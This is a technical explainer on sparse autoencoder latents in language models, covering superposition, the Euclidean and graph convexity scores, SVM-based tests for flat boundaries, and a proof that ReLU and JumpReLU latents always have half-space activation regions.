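# Geometric tests of learned sparse features: convexity of activation regions and linearity of decision boundaries

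## Sparse features and the regions of activation space where they fire

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of another network as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each entry in the list is called a latent, and the internal states for which a latent is above zero form a region in the space of possible states. Geometric tests of learned sparse features check whether this region is convex and whether its boundary is flat. The region is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. Its boundary is flat if a single hyperplane, the equivalent of a plane in many dimensions, separates the region from the rest of the space. Some researchers take these shapes as a sign that the latent corresponds to something real in the network. It is unclear how far that inference holds, because in two of the three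 common SAE designs every latent has a convex region with a flat boundary even before training.

### Neurons, superposition and directions

When a language model processes a token (a word or part of a word), each of its layers produces a list of numbers called the activation vector, which is a point in a space with one axis per number. Some layers apply a nonlinear function to each number separately, which distinguishes the axes from other directions in the space. Researchers call these axes neurons. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they are active for several concepts that people regard as unrelated. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests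 and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. A network could therefore store more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction instead of its own neuron. The concepts would then interfere, because the presence of one looks like the faint presence of others, but the interference is small when few concepts occur at once. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to store five synthetic signals in two dimensions. When the signals were dense, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each signal was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two opposed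 pairs, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because a network might store its concepts in perpendicular directions that do not line up with the neurons, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes. Bricken and colleagues describe another way that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. In their example, one neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally common, mutually exclusive kinds of context, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for one kind only, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for two kinds, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

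Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on the observer. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites Nick Cammarata's argument that the cat-and-car neuron detects a single shape that both objects share. On that reading, the neuron has one meaning that people have no word for.

Superposition presupposes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Elhage and colleagues split it into two claims. One is that an activation vector decomposes into parts that make sense independently, and the other is that each part has a fixed direction. If concept $i$ is present with strength $s_i$ and has direction $d_i$, then

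$$x = s_1 d_1 + s_2 d_2 + \dots$$

The strengths themselves may be very complicated functions of the input. Only the step from strengths to activation vector is linear.

### How an SAE encodes and rebuilds an activation vector

An SAE is an attempt to find such directions without a list of concepts to look for. Let $x$ be an activation vector with $n$ entries, and let the SAE have $d$ latents, usually many more than $n$. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, the SAE computes

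$$z = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad a = \text{Act}(z), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder subtracts a centring vector, multiplies by a matrix and adds a bias, which gives each latent a score. The activation rule $\text{Act}$ sets most scores to zero. The decoder sums the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each weighted by its latent's value, to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

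In the ReLU design, the activation rule replaces negative scores with zero, and training minimises the average over many activation vectors of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i .$$

The squared error measures how far the reconstruction is from the input, and the second term, an L1 penalty, favors codes with few and small entries; $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) multiplies each $a_i$ in the penalty by the length of its decoder column, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns. JumpReLU encoders use a learned threshold instead of zero and penalize the number of active latents. TopK encoders keep only the $k$ highest scores, so they need no penalty.

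Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, and focused their analysis on an SAE with 4,096 latents. Templeton and colleagues used up to about 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's production model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors. The loss does not refer to human concepts, the shape of regions, or what the larger network does with $x$ afterwards. Any meaning found in the latents is therefore an empirical finding about what sparse reconstruction produces.

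### From a direction to a region

Combining the two encoder biases into one number $b_i$ gives the score of latent $i$ a simple form:

$$z_i(x) = w_i \cdot x + b_i ,$$

where $w_i$ is row $i$ of the encoder matrix. The activation region is the set of all $x$ for which $a_i(x) > 0$. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, call it the receptive field, a term from neuroscience.

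The set of inputs that activate a latent depends on its bias and the activation rule as well as its direction $w_i$. In a plane, a ReLU latent with $w_i = (1, 0)$ and a bias of $-1$ fires wherever the first coordinate exceeds 1. With a bias of $-3$, it fires only where that coordinate exceeds 3, which might be a small fraction of the inputs that activated it before. Under TopK, whether a latent fires also depends on the other latents' scores, so a score high enough for one input may be too low for another.

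Templeton and colleagues use "feature direction" for the decoder column, which is what the latent contributes to the reconstruction. The region where the latent fires depends on the encoder row. These are separate parameters that can point in different directions, so a finding about the region's boundary may not apply to the direction people mean when they talk about the feature.

People usually interpret a latent by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for what they share. This is why Zhang and colleagues argue that a set of examples, rather than a vector, determines the interpretation. But the strongest examples cover only part of the region. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share is 25% where the latent is barely above zero and 98% where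 it exceeds 5. For an active ReLU latent, $a_i(x)/\|w_i\|$ equals the distance from $x$ to the boundary, so "Arabic script" describes the deep interior of the region. A test that counts every point above zero also includes the margin, where three in four active tokens are not Arabic script. Templeton and colleagues found a similar pattern in a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, whose weaker activations include other bridges and monuments. They expect very weak activations not to mean much, which may well be right, but those activations lie next to the boundary that a geometric test examines.

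### Why shape might matter

The argument for convexity is that it helps a network generalise. Suppose a network has learned to treat two activation vectors as instances of one concept. If the concept's region is convex, every point on the line segment between them also belongs to it, and the network can handle intermediate cases by interpolation without having been trained on them. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors built a theory of natural concepts on this idea. The argument applies only to the extent that the intermediate points correspond to sensible inputs, and many of them may be vectors that the network never produces.

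A flat boundary matters because a typical layer applies a linear function followed by a nonlinearity, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out whatever lies beyond the boundary in one step. Elhage and colleagues call concepts stored in this way linearly accessible. Retrieving a concept with a curved boundary would generally take more than one layer. Researchers can also detect a concept with a flat boundary using just a linear readout, which is a weighted sum with a threshold. Flatness is a stronger requirement than convexity, because the region on one side of a flat boundary (a half-space) is always convex, but a convex region such as a ball can have a curved boundary.

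Both shapes fit the linear representation hypothesis, though the fit is looser than it first appears. With directions of length one, projecting $x$ onto $d_i$ gives

$$d_i \cdot x = s_i + \sum_{j \neq i} s_j\,(d_j \cdot d_i).$$

If the directions are perpendicular, the sum of contributions from other concepts is zero, and the half-space where the projection is positive contains exactly the inputs in which the concept has positive strength. Under superposition the sum remains. In a regular pentagon, for example, neighbouring directions overlap by $\cos 72^\circ \approx 0.31$. A threshold of 0.5 then works well when only one concept is present at a time, at full strength. But if both neighbours of a concept are present without it, their contributions add up to 0.62 and the readout fires even though the concept is absent. Moving or bending the boundary would not help, because the two neighbours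 together produce the same activation vector as the middle concept alone at strength 0.62. Concepts can therefore be directions and still lack clean regions, unless they are sparse enough that interfering concepts rarely occur together.

There is also evidence that some concepts are not single directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) makes this point about interpretable features in general, and Hindupur and colleagues point to concepts that depend on the length of the activation vector and to days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. A flat boundary can separate any one day on the circle from the other six, but the whole ring is not convex because its centre is missing. A concept that occupies a shell between two lengths is not convex for the same reason.

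Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, argue that searching for global directions assumes linear separability. They instead model activation space as bell-shaped (Gaussian) regions, each with its own local directions of variation, and find that a broad concept such as emotion tends to span several neighbouring regions. If this is true of some concepts, a poor score for convexity or flatness would not show that the model lacks them.

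### Four sets that a test may examine

Statements about "the region of a feature" can refer to any of four sets, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

- The full region: every point of activation space at which the latent is above zero, whether or not the network ever produces that point.
- The region on the data: those activation vectors from real inputs that fall inside the full region.
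- The concept's examples: the activation vectors of all inputs to which people apply the concept.
- The points the model treats alike: activation vectors that one could exchange for each other at this layer without changing the relevant part of the network's output.

A latent's full region can be convex even when its region on the data is not, as Zhang and colleagues note for ReLU encoders. For example, a latent's half-space might contain a cluster of cat faces and a distant cluster of car fronts, with no real input between them. The full region is convex, but the region on the data consists of two separate clusters, and the latent is as polysemantic as the Inception neuron. A region can also match a concept exactly on every available input and still include large empty parts of activation space where new inputs could later fall. Zhang and colleagues therefore score agreement on the data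 and in the whole space separately, and a small error on one does not guarantee a small error on the other.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well regions on the data match the human concept "begins with a given letter" in 36 SAEs trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B. For each letter, they took the smallest region that contains 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. This region roughly matched the letter's tokens in only 5% of the combinations of SAE and letter. Most of the regions were too wide. For example, the one for "b" also contained tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox".

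The points that the model treats alike are the hardest to identify, because neither the encoder nor a set of human labels defines them. The SAE is not part of the original network, so later layers receive the activation vector and not the SAE's code. They will usually process two very close vectors in nearly the same way, even if the vectors lie on opposite sides of a latent's boundary. The boundary might still run close to a real division in the model's behaviour, but showing this requires changing activation vectors and observing the output. Human labels cannot replace this test, because the model may group inputs that people keep apart.

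### Three senses of "meaningful"

Calling a latent meaningful can mean that people can describe what activates it, that it matches a concept, or that the model uses it. One of these can be true without the others.

The evidence on how well latents can be described is mixed. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 randomly chosen latents with 100 randomly chosen neurons and found the latents significantly more interpretable on average. Shafran and colleagues could not directly interpret, from context, an average of 75% of the latents active in particular contexts. These results are compatible, since latents can be clearly more interpretable than neurons even if most of those active on a given text are hard to interpret.

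To match a concept, a latent must have a good description and also fire whenever the concept applies. The Arabic-script latent does not fire on some instances of the prefix "al-", where a different latent fires instead. Matches are usually scored with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of activating inputs that belong to the concept) and recall (the share of the concept's inputs that activate the latent). A latent that fires only on Arabic, but on just a fifth of it, would have a flawless description and an F1 of 0.33. Recall is harder to measure than precision, and Templeton and colleagues had trouble quantifying it because it is difficult to generate unbiased text about a concept.

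Whether the model uses a latent is a causal question. Bricken and colleagues warn that latents could in theory reflect patterns in the training text that are irrelevant to the network's function, since the SAE learns from activation vectors alone. They checked the Arabic latent by subtracting its contribution from the layer, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. Templeton and colleagues studied a latent for errors in code. It fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on a spelling mistake in English prose. They noted that this showed only what the latent responds to, so to test whether it also affects behaviour, they gave the model correct code and set the latent to three times its maximum value. The model produced an error message for a bug that did not exist.

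## How convexity and boundary linearity are measured

Most methods for measuring convexity and boundary linearity were developed to study a classifier's classes, or concepts for which people supplied examples. To apply one to an SAE latent, a researcher replaces "the model assigns this point to the class" with "the latent is above zero at this point", then chooses which inputs to sample and what to compare them with. Convexity and linearity can therefore each be measured in several ways, which can give different results for the same region.

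### The Euclidean convexity score

Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, developed two convexity scores for decision regions, meaning the sets of points that a model assigns to one class. Nobody can check every segment in a region, so the Euclidean convexity score relies on sampling:

1. Run the inputs through the network and collect the activation vectors, at the layer of interest, of all inputs that the model assigns to the class.
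2. Draw random pairs from this collection.
3. Place 10 equally spaced points on the straight segment between the two members of each pair.
4. Feed these artificial activation vectors into the remaining layers and record which of them the model still assigns to the class.
5. Take the share that stay in the class as the score of the pair, and average over pairs.

For a region $R$ and $P$ sampled pairs $(x_p, y_p)$, this gives

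$$E(R) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \mathbf{1}\big[(1-t_k)\,x_p + t_k\,y_p \in R\big],$$

where the fractions $t_k$ mark the 10 positions along the segment and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The software package that accompanies the paper, nnconvexity, uses up to 5,000 pairs per class by default. With that many independent pairs, the standard error of the average could not exceed $0.5/\sqrt{5000} \approx 0.007$. The pairs are not independent, because they reuse the same points, so Tětková and colleagues compute their error bars as if the sample size were the number of points in the class.

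For an SAE latent, step 4 takes much less computation, since the encoder alone determines membership. Each point requires one weighted sum for a ReLU latent, or one for every latent in the SAE for a TopK latent. But the latent's score then depends only on the encoder, whereas a class score depends on what the later layers do with the intermediate points and so carries some information about which activation vectors the model treats alike.

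The Euclidean score uses artificial points between the endpoints, so it requires a membership rule that applies everywhere in activation space. A list of human-labelled examples is not enough, because it has no labels for these points.

The score stays the same under any invertible affine map $x \mapsto Ax + b$, provided that the region moves along with the points. This follows from

$$A\big(tx + (1-t)y\big) + b = t(Ax+b) + (1-t)(Ay+b),$$

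so each sampled point lands at the same fraction of the way along the new segment. Rotating the space, shifting it, or stretching one axis has no effect. This is a desirable property, because a network can often absorb such a change into the weights of its next layer without any change in output, and a score that responded to it would partly measure an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

### How two islands can score 0.7

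A TopK encoder can produce a latent whose activation region has two separate parts. Zhang and colleagues give an example in a one-dimensional activation space, with three latents whose scores are $1$, $x+2$ and $2-x$. The encoder keeps the two highest scores, so the latent with the constant score is inactive where both of the others exceed 1. This happens exactly between $-1$ and $1$, which leaves the latent active wherever $|x|$ exceeds 1.

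On the segment from $-2$ to $2$, ten equally spaced interior points lie at about $\pm 0.18$, $\pm 0.55$, $\pm 0.91$, $\pm 1.27$ and $\pm 1.64$. Four of them are in the region, so the pair scores 0.4. If the ten points include the two endpoints, they lie at about $\pm 0.22$, $\pm 0.67$, $\pm 1.11$, $\pm 1.56$ and $\pm 2$, and the pair scores 0.6. Exactly half of the segment's length is in the region. The paper describes ten equidistant points on the segment, which fits either convention, so anyone comparing scores from different implementations should check which convention each one uses.

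Suppose that half of all sampled pairs lie within one island and score 1, while the other half run from $-2$ to $2$ and score 0.4. The average is 0.7, which might suggest a single region with a few dents. The distribution of pair scores would reveal the separate islands, because it has spikes at 1 and 0.4 with nothing in between.

On a segment from $-12$ to $12$, the sampled points miss the gap entirely. The interior points closest to the centre are at $\pm 1.09$, so all ten fall inside the region and the pair gets a perfect score of 1. Sampling can miss any gap narrower than the spacing between the points.

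Islands of unequal size are also hard to detect. If a share $q$ of the active inputs lies in one island and the rest in another, a random pair has one point in each with probability $2q(1-q)$. For $q = 0.95$ that is 9.5%, so the average stays above 0.9 even if every intermediate point on every segment between the islands lies outside the region. The average would therefore barely drop for a latent with an unrelated second meaning that accounts for one in twenty of its activations.

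### The graph convexity score

Activation vectors may lie near a curved surface within activation space, and a straight segment between two of them can leave that surface. The equivalent of a straight segment on a curved surface is a geodesic, such as the great-circle route between two cities on a globe. A region is geodesically convex if any two of its points have at least one geodesic between them that stays inside it. Tětková and colleagues approximate geodesics with paths through a graph of the data, an idea they take from ISOMAP, an older method for flattening curved datasets. The procedure is as follows:

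1. Turn every activation vector in the dataset into a node, including those outside the region.
2. Link each node to its 10 nearest neighbours, and set the length of each link to the Euclidean distance between the two nodes.
3. Draw random pairs of nodes from the region.
4. Find the shortest path between each pair with Dijkstra's algorithm, which works outward from one node and always extends the shortest route found so far.
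5. Score the path by the share of its intermediate nodes that belong to the region. A pair with a direct link scores 1, and a pair with no connecting path scores 0.
6. Average over the pairs.

If a path runs through three intermediate nodes and one of them lies outside the region, the pair scores 2/3. The endpoints never count.

Since every node is a real input, the score requires only labels for the data, not a rule for labeling the rest of the space. The labels can come from a model, people, or an algorithm. The *Supplementary Materials* (2025) to the journal version of the paper apply the score to 24 automatic clusterings of 5,000 images, using cluster numbers as labels. This is the closest of these applications to SAE latents, because nobody chose the groups in advance. One graph can also be used for every latent at a given layer, since latents differ only in which nodes they mark as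 members. But the number of pairwise distances grows with the square of the dataset's size. The 168,964 tokens on which Zhang and colleagues studied first letters would require about 14 billion distances.

If labels are assigned at random to $m$ classes of equal size, the graph score comes out at roughly $1/m$, since that is the chance that any intermediate node happens to be a member. The *Supplementary Materials* therefore rescale the score when comparing different numbers of classes:

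$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - b}{1 - b}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{m}.$$

With $m = 10$ classes, correcting for chance turns a raw score of 0.55 into 0.5. For a latent, the natural counterpart of $1/m$ is the share of inputs on which it is active. If a latent fires on one token in a thousand, this share is about 0.001, so the correction barely changes the score, and even a loose cluster of activations would score far above chance.

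The graph score also depends on how many points the dataset contains, even when the region stays the same. Suppose the two islands from the previous example are the intervals from $-2$ to $-1$ and from $1$ to $2$, and the dataset has no points in the gap. With six points in each island, a point has only five neighbours on its own side, so at least five of its ten links cross the gap. All paths run through members, and the score is 1. With twelve points in each island, the ten nearest neighbours of every point are on its own side, so no path crosses the gap. About half of all pairs have one point in each island, so the score falls to about 0.5.

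Tětková and colleagues note that sparse data creates links between distant points, and that too few links per node split the graph into disconnected pieces. In pilot experiments they found negligible differences between various numbers of neighbours, and they settled on 10. Shortest paths in such graphs provably converge to geodesics as the dataset grows, but the proofs require the number of links per node to grow too, and they are simplest for graphs that link all points within a fixed distance rather than a fixed number of neighbours. A rare latent, with perhaps a few dozen active tokens in the sample, is far from that limit.

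Another possible problem with high-dimensional data is hubness, where a few points are among the nearest neighbours of very many others and lie on a large share of the shortest paths. Tětková and colleagues found only mild hubness in most of their datasets, but anyone applying the score to another model's activations would have to check for it again.

The graph score is invariant to fewer changes of coordinates than the Euclidean score. It stays the same under changes that preserve all distances, such as rotations, or scale them all by the same factor, but stretching a single axis can alter it. For example, the point $(1,0)$ is closer to the origin than $(0,2)$, but after a threefold stretch of the horizontal axis it is farther away. The links then differ, and so may the paths. Standardising each coordinate before the analysis can therefore change a latent's graph score but not its Euclidean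 score.

### Regions that pass one score and fail the other

The half-space with separate clusters of cat faces and car fronts has a Euclidean score of 1, but its graph score can be much lower. The shortest path from a cat to a car may run through inputs on the other side of the boundary, or there may be no path at all. If there is no path and the clusters are of equal size, the graph score is about 0.5. The graph score is therefore more useful for a suspected polysemantic latent, because it reflects the lack of real inputs between the clusters.

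A ring shows the opposite pattern, with a high graph score and a low Euclidean score. Suppose a latent is active on inputs whose distance from some centre is between 0.9 and 1.1, and the dataset contains no inputs near the centre. Paths through the graph follow the ring, so the graph score is 1. But for two members on opposite sides, each at distance 1 from the centre, all ten interior points of the segment lie within 0.82 of the centre. None of them is in the region, so that pair's Euclidean score is 0.

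If the dataset contained other inputs near the centre, the shortest paths could cut across the ring through them, and the graph score would fall. The score therefore depends on the dataset as well as the region, so adding inputs can change it even if the model and the SAE stay fixed.

Tětková and colleagues link one score to generalisation by interpolating along straight lines, and the other to generalisation by interpolating along the surface on which the data lies. Across the classes they measured, the scores correlate at 0.57, so neither can replace the other.

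A region with a perfect graph score can still vary internally. The *Supplementary Materials* compare the score with the polytope lens, a method that counts how many neurons switch on or off between two points of the same class. In a constructed example with three neurons, one class has a graph score of 1 although its points differ by 1.8 neurons on average. The class is connected but includes several patterns of neural activity.

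### Flat boundaries and convex hulls

The tests for a flat boundary rely on the theorem that a hyperplane can strictly separate two finite sets of points if and only if their convex hulls do not intersect. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex set that contains them. In a plane, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

If the convex hulls of two sets share a point, no linear score can be positive on the whole first set and negative on the whole second. The shared point is a weighted average of members of the first set and also of members of the second, so the score there would have to be both positive and negative. If the hulls are disjoint, the shortest segment between them has positive length, and the hyperplane that bisects it at right angles separates the two sets.

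Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, use an example with four animals to show why a concept may fail this test even in a network that works well. Suppose an image classifier distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras, and its last step is linear. To succeed, it has to place the classes so that a flat boundary separates any two of them, as it would if they were at the four corners of a square. But if tigers and zebras are at opposite corners, the convex hull of the striped animals is one diagonal and that of the plain animals is the other. The diagonals cross, so no flat boundary separates striped animals from plain ones. Training would not prevent this arrangement, because it included no labels for stripes.

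In practice, researchers can test for intersecting hulls with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the widest possible gap between two sets. It finds $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 - \xi_i, \quad \xi_i \ge 0,$$

where $y_i$ is $+1$ for one set and $-1$ for the other, and $\xi_i$ is the amount by which point $i$ violates the gap. The constant $C$ is the price of violations. As $C$ grows, the SVM approaches the hard-margin version, which permits none.

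Zhang and colleagues apply the test to pairs of human concepts. They center the activation vectors on the midpoint between the two class means and divide them by the median distance between members of different classes, so that a given $C$ has the same meaning for every pair. They start at $C = 10^4$ and multiply it by 100 after each fit as long as errors remain and their number keeps changing, up to four fits. If a fit makes no errors, the hulls are disjoint. If the last fit still makes errors, they classify the hulls as overlapping and report the fraction of each concept's points on the wrong side.

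A fit without errors proves that the two sets of points are linearly separable, since anyone can check that the hyperplane separates them. Remaining errors are weaker evidence that the sets are not separable, because an SVM with a finite $C$ may leave a few errors even when the convex hulls are disjoint but extremely close.

For disjoint hulls, Zhang and colleagues also report the hard-margin SVM's margin, $2/\|w\|$, which equals the shortest distance between the hulls. For example, if one set contains the points $-2$ and $-1$ and the other contains $1$ and $2$, the margin is 2. The median distance between members of different sets is 3, so the rescaled margin is $2/3 \approx 0.67$. To ensure that the margin does not depend on $C$, they solve the hard-margin problem again for the points near the boundary and bound the error of the solution.

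The margin is useful because it distinguishes a narrow gap from a wide one, which a yes-or-no test of separability does not. But it depends entirely on the closest points, so a single mislabelled input can shrink it to zero or make the hulls intersect. Stretching one axis also changes the margin, although any invertible affine map preserves separability. Passing the separability test means little when there are few points and many dimensions, because even arbitrary labels are then likely to be separable.

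### Separating a concept from one rival or from all of them

Zhang and colleagues run the test on each pair of concepts and on each concept against the union of all the others. With ten concepts, there are 45 pairwise tests and 10 one-against-rest tests. A concept that passes against the rest also passes every pairwise test, because a hyperplane that separates it from all the others separates it from each of them. But a concept can pass every pairwise test and still fail against the rest. If three clusters lie in a row, for example, a flat boundary can separate the middle one from either neighbour, but no single flat boundary can separate it from both, because the convex hull of the two outer clusters contains it.

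Ordered concepts are natural candidates for this pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that 1-star sentences in Yelp reviews were the easiest to separate from sentences with other ratings, and that 4-star sentences, which have neighbouring ratings on both sides, were the hardest.

The distinction matters for SAEs because a single ReLU latent has only one flat boundary. Zhang and colleagues prove that one latent can match a concept exactly on a finite dataset if and only if the concept passes the one-against-rest test. Several latents that must all be active together can match more concepts, because each adds its own boundary. They can match a concept exactly if and only if the convex hull of the concept's inputs contains no other inputs.

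This condition is weaker even than pairwise separability. Suppose the examples of one concept form a small disc, surrounded by a ring of examples of another. The hull of the ring contains the disc, so the pairwise test fails. But no point of the ring lies in the hull of the disc, and a few latents can separate the two with a polygon around the disc. An SAE may therefore still be able to represent a concept that fails the standard tests. Passing them establishes only that suitable latents could exist, since the proofs rely on freely chosen encoder weights and do not show that training would find them.

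### Measuring partial separability

When two sets overlap, the number of SVM errors gives a rough measure of how badly. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, propose a more exact one that treats the two sets differently. Their measure considers only half-spaces that contain every point of a target set $A$, and counts how many points of a competing set $B$ must come along:

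$$s(A,B) = 1 - \frac{1}{|A|}\,\min_{H \supseteq A} |B \cap H| .$$

The minimum is over all half-spaces $H$ that contain $A$. The measure equals 1 exactly when a flat boundary separates the sets. It is negative when every such half-space contains more points from the other set than from $A$.

The measure depends on which inputs are the target, as the two islands show. Suppose the latent is active on four inputs, at $\pm 1.5$ and $\pm 2$, and inactive on three, at $-0.5$, $0$ and $0.5$. If the active inputs are the target, any half-space that contains all four also contains the three inactive ones, so the measure is $1 - 3/4 = 0.25$. If the inactive inputs are the target, a boundary just below $-0.5$ excludes the left island but includes the right one, so the measure is $1 - 2/3 \approx 0.33$.

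The measure is invariant under injective affine maps, including maps into a higher-dimensional space. Wei and colleagues can therefore attribute any change between two layers to the nonlinearity, provided that the linear step loses no information. They developed the measure for classifier classes, and it is awkward for SAE latents and rare concepts for two reasons. First, dividing by $|A|$ produces extreme values when the target is small. For example, a concept with 100 examples and 1,000 unavoidable intruders scores $-9$. Second, every target point must stay inside the half-space, so one stray example can force the boundary outwards and admit many intruders that an SVM would have excluded by misclassifying that example.

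The measure is hard to compute exactly, so for trained networks Wei and colleagues search for good half-spaces and keep the best one that contains the whole target, which gives a lower bound. A value of 1 proves that the sets are separable, but a value below 1 could mean either that they overlap or that the search missed a better boundary.

### Comparing linear and flexible classifiers

The hull test covers only the sampled points, and a boundary that separates them perfectly may do badly on new inputs. A common alternative is to train two classifiers on the same examples of a concept, one restricted to flat boundaries and one that can use curved ones, and compare their accuracy on held-out inputs. If both do well, a flat boundary is enough. If only the flexible classifier does well, the concept can be recovered from the activation vectors, but its boundary is probably not flat. If both do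 badly, the layer may not encode the concept, or there may be too few examples to find it.

Crabbé and van der Schaar build their method on this comparison. The standard approach before theirs, the concept activation vector, fits a linear classifier to examples with and without a concept and takes the direction perpendicular to the boundary as the concept's direction. This assumes that a flat boundary exists. Concept Activation Regions rely on a weaker assumption, which they call concept smoothness, that activation space divides into a region where the concept is mostly present and one where it is mostly absent, and that nearby points in densely populated areas belong to the same region. A region can have any shape and can consist of several pieces.

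To find it, they use a kernel $\kappa(h, h')$, a function that is large when two activation vectors are close and small when they are far apart. With $N$ positive examples $p_n$ and $N$ negative examples $q_n$, the concept density at a point $h$ is

$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\kappa(h, p_n) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\kappa(h, q_n).$$

The density is positive where positive examples predominate. In the example of the four animals, let the square have sides of length 1 and let $\kappa(h,h') = e^{-\gamma\|h-h'\|^2}$ with some $\gamma > 0$. The tiger corner is at distance 0 from itself, $\sqrt{2}$ from the zebras, and 1 from the lions and the cows, so its density for stripes is

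$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + e^{-2\gamma}\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(2e^{-\gamma}\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - e^{-\gamma}\big)^2 > 0 .$$

The zebra corner has the same value and the other two corners have its negative. The density therefore sorts all four animals correctly, which no flat boundary can do. Evaluating the density requires a pass over all examples, so in practice Crabbé and van der Schaar fit an SVM with the same kind of kernel. The SVM keeps only the examples that matter for the boundary. Because the kernel depends only on distances, rotations and shifts don't affect the resulting region, but stretching an axis does.

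Crabbé and van der Schaar compared linear and flexible classifiers on networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird photographs, with concepts such as "contains a loop" or the colour of a wing. For each concept and layer, they trained on 200 positive and 200 negative examples and tested on a balanced set of 100 others. The flexible classifier was substantially more accurate, especially in the later layers. They suggest this is likely because the early layers have more dimensions, which usually makes linear separation easier. This complicates comparisons between layers, because the gap can widen when a layer has fewer dimensions, even if the concept is no more tangled.

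They also used the regions to estimate how strongly each class is associated with each concept, by measuring the share of the class's examples that fall inside the concept's region. These shares correlated with the true proportions at 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for the scores from concept activation vectors. However, those scores measure how often moving along the concept's direction raises the predicted probability of the class, not how often the concept is present. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about flat and curved boundaries than the accuracy gap is.

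Some concepts can be identified with a flat boundary. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer and tested whether it had learned the five grades that doctors assign to tumours. For this test they used a linear kernel, which gives a flat boundary, and identified the grades with 90% to 100% accuracy.

If a flexible classifier outperforms a linear one, that is evidence against a flat boundary, but not against convexity. The same gap can appear when the region is a ball surrounded by other data, which is convex, or two separate clusters, which together are not. One could distinguish these cases by computing the Euclidean convexity score of the region the flexible classifier has learned, since the classifier can determine whether any point on a line segment is in that region.

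## What the encoder's design fixes in advance

An SAE encoder's formula can determine the results of some of these tests before anyone trains the SAE or collects data. ReLU and JumpReLU encoders guarantee that a latent's full activation region is convex and has a flat boundary. TopK encoders leave more undetermined, though less than one might expect.

### Why ReLU and JumpReLU latents have half-spaces

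Let $p$ and $q$ be two activation vectors and let $t$ be a fraction between 0 and 1. The score of latent $i$ at a point on the segment between them is

$$z_i\big((1-t)p + tq\big) = (1-t)\,w_i\cdot p + t\,w_i\cdot q + b_i = (1-t)\,z_i(p) + t\,z_i(q),$$

because $(1-t)b_i + tb_i = b_i$. The score of a mixture is the mixture of the scores. A ReLU latent is active wherever its score exceeds zero, and a weighted average of two positive numbers is positive. If the latent is active at $p$ and $q$, it is therefore active on the whole segment. For JumpReLU, the same argument works with the learned threshold $\theta_i$ in place of zero.

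The region is therefore convex. The same argument with the inequality reversed shows that the inactive points also form a convex set. The two sets meet where $w_i \cdot p + b_i$ equals zero or the threshold, a hyperplane perpendicular to $w_i$. The only exception, as Zhang and colleagues note for ReLU, is a latent with $w_i = 0$. Its score is the same everywhere, so its region is either empty or the whole space.

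A JumpReLU latent with bias $b_i$ and threshold $\theta_i$ has the same activation region as a ReLU latent with bias $b_i - \theta_i$, so no test of the region's shape can distinguish them. They differ only in the values they take inside the region. The ReLU latent rises gradually from zero at the boundary, while the JumpReLU latent jumps to $\theta_i$.

The proof does not depend on training, the data or the network that produced the activation vectors. A latent with random encoder weights $w_i$ still gets a Euclidean convexity score of exactly 1 for any pair of active inputs. The convex hulls of its active and inactive inputs never intersect, because the encoder's hyperplane separates them. The directional measure of Wei and colleagues is also 1, whichever set is the target. A perfect result on any of these tests is therefore no evidence that a ReLU latent is meaningful. A result below 1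 would indicate a rounding error or a bug in the code.

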